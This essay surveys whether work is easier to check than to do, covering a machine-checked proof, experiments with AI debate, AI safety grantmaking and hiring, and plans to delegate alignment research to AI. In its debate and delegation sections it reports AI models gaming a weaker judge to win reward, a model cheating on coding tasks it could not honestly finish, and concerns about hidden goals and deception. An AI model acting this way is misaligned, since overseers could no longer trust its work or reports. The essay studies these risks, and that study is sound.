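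The episode is a mixed lesson in testing for oneself. Wentworth could easily find out whether his unit cooled the room. Finding out how much better it might have been took a dozen thermometers and a control run, and the answer still depended on the baseline. He concluded that a measure will usually fail to capture what the tester meant it to, especially on the first attempt. The remedies were cheap. One reader suggested alternating the hoses at a fixed thermostat setting and reading the energy use off a $30 meter. But readers who understood heat flow had to explain what had gone wrong, and most buyers don't have such readers.

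### Whether checking is easier than doing

Wentworth returned to the subject in 2024 in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. Christiano has said that checking a piece of work is easier than producing it. Wentworth suspected him of believing something stronger, that checking is generally easy. Wentworth thought that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find faults that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. In the comments he gave the example of a desk, chair and screen that hold his neck at an awkward angle. The pain comes much later, and tracing it to the furniture takes some work.

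Several commenters replied that he was attacking the wrong claim. One said that you can tell a water bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one. Another said that hidden faults in a refrigerator matter to the argument only if building a better one from scratch is easier than noticing them. A third said that Christiano doesn't think checking is easy, and that he hires well because he considers it hard to tell whether someone is good at their job.

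Whether judging a job is easier than doing it matters to someone deciding whether to do the job or delegate it. It matters little to a patient who could never perform the operation. Judging surgeons is easier than surgery, but the patient may still be unable to judge them well enough to survive.

One commenter accused Wentworth of sliding from "some properties are hard to check" to "most important properties are hard to check". Wentworth answered that one hard-to-check property is enough if the buyer can't do without it, and suggested strategic deception as a possible example for AI systems. His argument is strong where one missed fault is fatal, but much weaker for furniture. Another commenter observed that the main danger is work the reviewer wrongly believes they have understood, because a reviewer who can't follow the work can reject it or ask for an explanation.

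People sometimes cite the computer science class NP as evidence that work is generally easier to check than to do, but it can't show this because it includes only problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most researchers believe some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check, but that doesn't help a buyer whose problem is outside the class. One comment gave the example of ordering software from a contractor. Tools can prove that a program meets a specification, but writing the specification may take as much work as writing the program. Even after a product built by a hundred people fails at launch, they may never learn whose part was to blame.

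More computing power would not solve this because, as another commenter put it, nobody has turned "the best refrigerator for me" into a problem a computer could work on, even slowly.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics is the field where people can most often write down exactly what they want. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. The proof implies that multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic steps, and that no method can do fundamentally better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that the best methods known before then took about n^2.371 steps, and that many researchers expected the true exponent to be 2.

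The paper is 111 pages long, and very few people could judge it by reading it. But OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Another tool, Comparator, confirms that the proof establishes exactly the given statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A buyer who knows no algebra can therefore trust the checker without trusting whoever wrote the proof. In October, OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers because of a sign error, and none of them had a machine-checked version.

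The buyer must still judge whether the formal statement is the one they wanted. This one is short, and concerns how fast the number of operations needed for an exact answer must grow in programs that add, subtract and multiply. Maier points out that it leaves out division, which the theorem in the paper allows. The mathematician Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that removing division does not change the exponent over infinite number systems, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but an outsider would need an expert to tell them that. The formal version also omits the paper's exact lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions for each size of grid. A company that wanted faster software might be disappointed even by a correct theorem, because it counts operations on very large grids and does not measure running time on a real machine.

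Reading one short statement is still far easier than reading 111 pages, and one trustworthy reader can do it for many buyers. Understanding why the result holds takes more than reading the statement. Shpilka (2026) gives a human expert's account of the faster method in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

### Choosing between better-informed debaters

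A buyer can ask two experts to argue over a question that nobody can state formally, and then decide between them. Goldman thought laypeople could learn something from such exchanges, and researchers have tested the idea with AI systems as the experts.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people and used ten scientific topics that few of them would know, such as mirror life. In the main experiment, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of them, and chose again. By design, about half the participants began with a mistaken general view of the topic. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single AI adviser, which defended the true statement in half the sessions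 and the false one in the rest. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% is not far above a coin toss. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined individual answers into votes weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate with each other afterwards added nothing. A buyer with a hard choice might therefore benefit from showing the same arguments to several people and collecting their answers separately.

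A single adviser can talk people out of correct answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged statements about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.0%, but this average combines two opposite effects. Judges who started out wrong changed their minds 75% of the time when the adviser was right, while judges who started out right gave up the correct answer 51% of the time when the adviser was wrong. Advisers were more persuasive when they were right, but not by nearly enough for a buyer to rely on.

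In both experiments, one of the two debaters always argued for the correct answer, but a buyer who picks two claimants from a field full of fake experts can't be sure that either is right.

Debate may also help partly by giving judges access to evidence. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped judges who could not see the text under discussion when the debaters could quote from it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Conversely, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many judges in earlier experiments with single advisers went wrong because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

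Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees everything but is less capable. AI models judged solutions to programming problems and logic puzzles, which one stronger model proposed and another criticised. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Five pairings is a small sample, but the result suggests a second opinion is most useful when it points to a specific fault the buyer can check.

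Weaker judges may need a format other than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judge did 6.3% better on average when the advisers worked through their disagreement step by step than when they debated. Stronger judges did slightly worse with this approach. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

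Advisers can also learn what persuades a particular judge, much as fake experts learn which filters buyers use. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model soon learned to get wrong answers past the judge, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers added a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. The researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, its critiques kept getting longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones.

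## Funding, hiring, deference and delegation in AI safety

The researchers who ran those debate experiments could score the judges because they already knew the right answers, which alignment researchers rarely do. A developer wants to know whether a powerful AI system will behave well once people depend on it. But Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that nobody can safely find out by deploying the system where it could do serious harm. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as tests of a model's honesty or smaller models trained to misbehave. Someone must then judge how far a good result on the substitute carries over to the real system.

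Other sciences recover from bad judgment by trying again. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's 1905 theory led them to abandon the idea. lc made an exception for alignment because its researchers may not get a second try.

Wentworth thinks the AI safety problems that show up early matter least, because people hardly need research to stop a danger they can see coming. That seems too quick, because a problem can persist even when anyone can see it. For example, Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks it had no honest way to complete.

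### Who decides where the money goes

In July 2023 Wentworth's post *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported, mostly from word of mouth, that grantmakers had for years had more money than projects worth funding, but that this had reversed within a month or two. One commenter blamed the late-2022 bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had drawn many people into the field.

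Other commenters doubted that money was the whole problem. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, had told one of them that they lacked qualified people to give money away fast enough. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the smaller Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. A large grant probably takes about as much work to process as a small one, and funders who are short of time rely on reputation, so a well-known organization might get $1 million more easily than an unknown researcher could get $10,000. But Open Philanthropy had also publicly raised its standard for funding, which suggests that money was short too.

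When someone asked about government money, Wentworth replied that he would rather the field had no funding at all. A politician who cannot judge research will either spend for political reasons or defer to the field's recognized experts. Wentworth argued that the typical researcher, rather than the best one, determines which ideas spread in a field. He called this the median researcher problem. In psychology, his example, the best researchers knew enough statistics to spot a bad study but the median researcher did not, so bad studies became famous. If a government put $100 billion a year into alignment, he expected useless projects to grow to more than 90% of the field, and the people running them would then set the standard for the next round of grants.

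He compared the result to a folk tale in which a farmer ties a ribbon around the tree where a leprechaun has buried his gold. The farmer comes back with a shovel and finds a ribbon on every tree. Good research might still get funded, but nobody could find it.

Wentworth thought that private funders had done better because they understood the problem well enough to take it up before it was fashionable. One commenter who had talked with funders disagreed, saying that most rely on superficial markers and seldom look into technical details. Others pointed out that machine learning progresses well with largely public money, and that France, with its many publicly funded permanent posts, has won 13 of 66 Fields Medals in mathematics, against 15 for the United States. These examples are weaker than they look, because mathematicians can check each other's proofs and machine learning has benchmarks.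 Wentworth conceded that cancer research advances despite waste because clinical trials eventually show what works.

A harder question was why private funders should be better than public ones at telling good alignment research from bad. Wentworth's answer relies on who the early funders happened to be, and it gives no reason to expect later funders to judge as well. He was also less sure about the harm from blind funding than his first reply suggested. Leaving aside the risk that the money would speed up AI development, he was confident only that blind funding would achieve less than a tenth of what it would if results grew in proportion to money.

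The later funders are now arriving. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went public on 18 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three pools of money that the company, its staff and its founders have set aside for giving. At the closing share price on 23 November, they are worth roughly the following amounts.

| Source | Value | When the money can move |
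|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Staff pledges and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Mostly after a lockup of up to 180 days |
| The seven founders' pledges | $118 billion | Mostly after up to a year, and the pledges are not binding |

Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that charities working on causes from global health to animal welfare hope for a share. But even 1% a year of the first two pools would be about $1.4 billion, more than the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) expected to give to AI projects in 2026.

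A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full-time. When Coefficient's technical safety team tripled in size, its grants grew from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and the team thought the impact of each dollar had stayed about the same. If so, good projects had gone unfunded because there were too few people to evaluate them. But the team was judging its own grants, and most of the newer projects have had little time to show results.

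Judging grant applicants may also be easier than Coefficient suggests. When it advertised for more grantmakers in May 2026, a commenter who had done grantmaking for the Survival and Flourishing Fund brought up that fund's approach. It hires people who know the field to investigate applicants for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars using common sense. He named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million. Either this method works and Coefficient could copy it, or the fund should stop using it.

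A senior grantmaker at Coefficient replied that some of these groups wanted other donors to avoid depending on one, some could use more money but less effectively than the alternatives, and some were waiting in a queue. In a few cases he also knew something discouraging that a part-timer might have missed. Only this last reason suggests that part-timers choose badly, and he gave no examples. For organizations with a public record, a sensible person with a free month may choose nearly as well as a specialist.

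Another view is that good projects are scarcer than people who can recognize them. Coefficient's behaviour partly supports this. It closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time designing missing projects and looking for people to lead them. One of its best-known successes began in 2019 with $250,000 for a student-run summer program. That program became MATS, which trained five researchers in its first group and now takes around 100 at a time. This looks like good judgment, though a fair test would count every small grant from that period.

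AI safety funding also depends heavily on the judgement of a small group of people. By one estimate from early 2025, more than half of charitable money for AI safety came from one foundation, Good Ventures, through Coefficient. If its advisers underrate a line of research, few others can afford to fund it instead. Anthropic's staff could become a second large source of money, and they know far more about AI than the average politician. But their wealth depends on an AI company, and some people in the field expect them to favour technical research over campaigns to slow the industry down.

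### Hiring people whose work is hard to grade

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on alignment since the early 2000s, argued in 2022 that it would not reliably work for a rich funder to skip the proposals and hire the cleverest people alive. Famous geniuses mostly made their names in fields where others could quickly see that their results were good, so a funder cannot tell from their records how they would do without that feedback. They might not know which parts of alignment are hard, and neither they nor the funder could tell whether they were making progress. This is an unusual version of the buyer's problem because the buyer has found a real expert, but in another subject.

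The case for trying anyway is that it would be cheap by current standards. Fifty outstanding mathematicians at $5 million each would cost $250 million, a quarter of what Coefficient planned to spend this year. That might be a bargain if even one of them made a real advance and somebody recognized it. They would also have to want the job, and people who can already choose their own problems may not care much about a higher salary. Those who move mainly for the money may be the wrong ones to hire.

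The field mostly selects younger people through competitive programs. MATS admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that the program leads to jobs, but much weaker evidence that it picks the right people, because employers may treat a place at MATS as a credential. Testing whether it does would require comparing the later research of applicants who narrowly got a place with that of applicants who narrowly missed one, and someone would still have to grade that research.

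Coefficient has had trouble hiring grantmakers, whose job is to supply judgment. It often ends a hiring round with fewer than it planned, although plenty of bright young people apply. A former Coefficient grantmaker explained that a manager can review a researcher's work before it goes anywhere, but a grantmaker's mistakes are more serious and harder to check quickly. Organizations are therefore slow to delegate grantmaking authority. Coefficient says it does hire generalists straight out of university. When it named some, a reader pointed out that they had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

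This is roughly what we would expect if Wentworth is right, because a funder short of people with good judgment needs good judgment to hire them. The former grantmaker also offered a more ordinary explanation, that Coefficient may have been too slow to hire.

### Whom to defer to

People who cannot assess alignment research often defer to someone who seems able to. But they still have to choose whom to defer to, and the field's best-known thinkers disagree. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, recalls in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) that people in 2021 were confused about whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about how fast AI would take off. Both made reasonable points, and onlookers could not tell which points were correct.

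A beginner may still do better by deferring, even with a poor choice of adviser. Suppose that when judging which of two research directions is more promising, the beginner is right 55% of the time, a real expert 80%, and a fake expert 50%. Following an adviser who has probability q of being real gives the right answer with probability 0.5 + 0.3q, which beats the beginner's own guess once q is above one in six. In the earlier example of 1,000 claimants, an adviser who had passed one filter had only a 7.5% chance of being real, so the beginner would do better without them. An adviser who had passed three independent filters had a 57% chance, and by following them the beginner would be right about 67% of the time.

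This reasoning suits a beginner who has to decide today, but it can harm the field if everyone follows it. Like Goldman's disciple, a hundred newcomers who adopt one leader's view add no evidence for it, but they look like a consensus to a politician. They also never find out whether their own judgment would have improved. To avoid this, they can act on the expert's view but record their own, and see over time which does better.

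Yudkowsky has often complained that the field can't recognize research he considers good unless he looks at it himself. A LessWrong user suggested a prediction market in which traders would bet on whether Yudkowsky, Wentworth or Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, would approve of each research proposal. A funder would pay for the most promising proposals, and the three would then judge a random sample to settle the bets. Another user replied that the three spend hardly any time assessing research, that traders would learn too slowly if they had to wait a year for results, and that grantmakers could practise on finished research instead. The market would apply three people's judgment to many more proposals, but it would spread their mistakes just as widely, and applicants would learn to tailor their proposals to suit the three.

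Wentworth's argument also applies to him. Readers who believe that outsiders can't recognize expertise have little reason to take his word for which funders understand alignment. They can still check the steps of his reasoning, and this is one reason to trust an argument more than the person making it.

### Handing the research to AI

Many AI companies plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (March 2023), Wentworth objected that this would put people in the position of the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thought the sketch too optimistic because it starts with a real expert in the room.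 A client who knows that little would be at least as likely to hire someone equally clueless, or someone happy to hide the problems.

In Wentworth's AI example, a person asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has proposed. The model responds with a likely continuation of the text. A colleague inspects its internal activity and finds no attempt to deceive, so the boss decides to trust the answer. Nobody has lied, but the answer has little to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler, and he thought trying again would not fix them because people can't correct a failure they don't notice.

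A better interface might prevent some errors, but its designer would have to know which errors to prevent. Wentworth thought the best remedy was for the people giving the orders to learn more about alignment themselves. Partial knowledge would still help, in proportion to how much they learned, since a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to question that answer.

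One reader objected that this proves too much, since companies outsource mental work all the time. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, made a similar point in her review of the post. She thought Wentworth had not properly dealt with Christiano's principle that checking is easier than producing, which is the main hope for delegation. If the principle were mostly false, she argued, someone who had solved alignment could not convince others any better than someone who had got it wrong, and she didn't think the world was like that. But she accepted much of the worry. People might train an AI to explain its answers well and still be unable to test whether its explanations about alignment were reliable, because they are amateurs in that field. She thought delegation might help a cautious developer who moved one step at a time, with safeguards that nobody yet knows how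 to build, but that a reckless developer who asked its AI for advice would get reckless plans.

Clymer tried to answer the objection directly. In his proposal, human graders don't need to know the right conclusion, but they must recognize good habits of inquiry. They would ask an AI questions on which they had no strong views, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and score it on how it responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. Developers could then withhold everything published after 2020 and see whether the AI rediscovered the main results of later research. This would give the AI the kind of track record Goldman valued most, but only on questions that people have since answered. Developers would still have to hope that the same habits carried over to unanswered questions.

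Clymer's plan works only if the AI starts out more or less honest and stays that way. He compared it to a human research community, which usually corrects itself given enough time. A critic replied that most groups of people asked to solve alignment would drift into doing something else, and that AI systems could drift in stranger ways. Another complained that today's models make mathematical mistakes so plausible that finding them takes longer than doing the work from scratch. If that is common, even a capable grader gains little from delegating.

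Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that some types of alignment research are much easier to evaluate than others and so are the natural place to start. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports a success on research of this easier kind. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce one specific fault at a time, such as deception or flattery, and tests chosen in advance decided whether a method worked. After six hours of trial and error, the agents on average beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve their results. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans had up to eight hours to think of an idea but could not refine it against the scores. Still, a funder could have understood the result without knowing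 how any of the methods worked.

People agree much less when they have to judge research without such tests. For *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 AI-written research proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56. By the standard formula for pooled ratings, the averages of two panels of five such experts would correlate at about 0.86, so a funder can get more consistent scores by paying more graders. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all the graders share, however. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), 50 people with graduate degrees and a background in computing or AI compared pairs of AI-written research reports. They agreed with each other 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They were paid participants from an online platform, so leading researchers might do better.

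AI graders are improving but are not yet reliable. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) pairs experiments from published machine learning papers with versions that contain a deliberate flaw. Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder version 77.9% of the time, but the researchers estimate that only about 86% of the pairs were valid, so some of its apparent errors may come from problems with the test. The models tested tended to prefer a flawed design when it looked more specific, transparent or conventional, which is also how a fake expert would try to look.

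Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to get worse as developers train AI on human approval, because the mistakes that survive will be the ones reviewers miss. They also worry about how people combine many results. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a new system is secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten AI-written papers each halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if they all share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they provide no evidence if it is, the probability is about 5%, roughly fifty times higher, even if every paper is otherwise sound.

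*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before any of it is too hard for experts to understand. An expert who could have found the flaw in any one of ten papers may run out of time and approve all ten without reading them properly.
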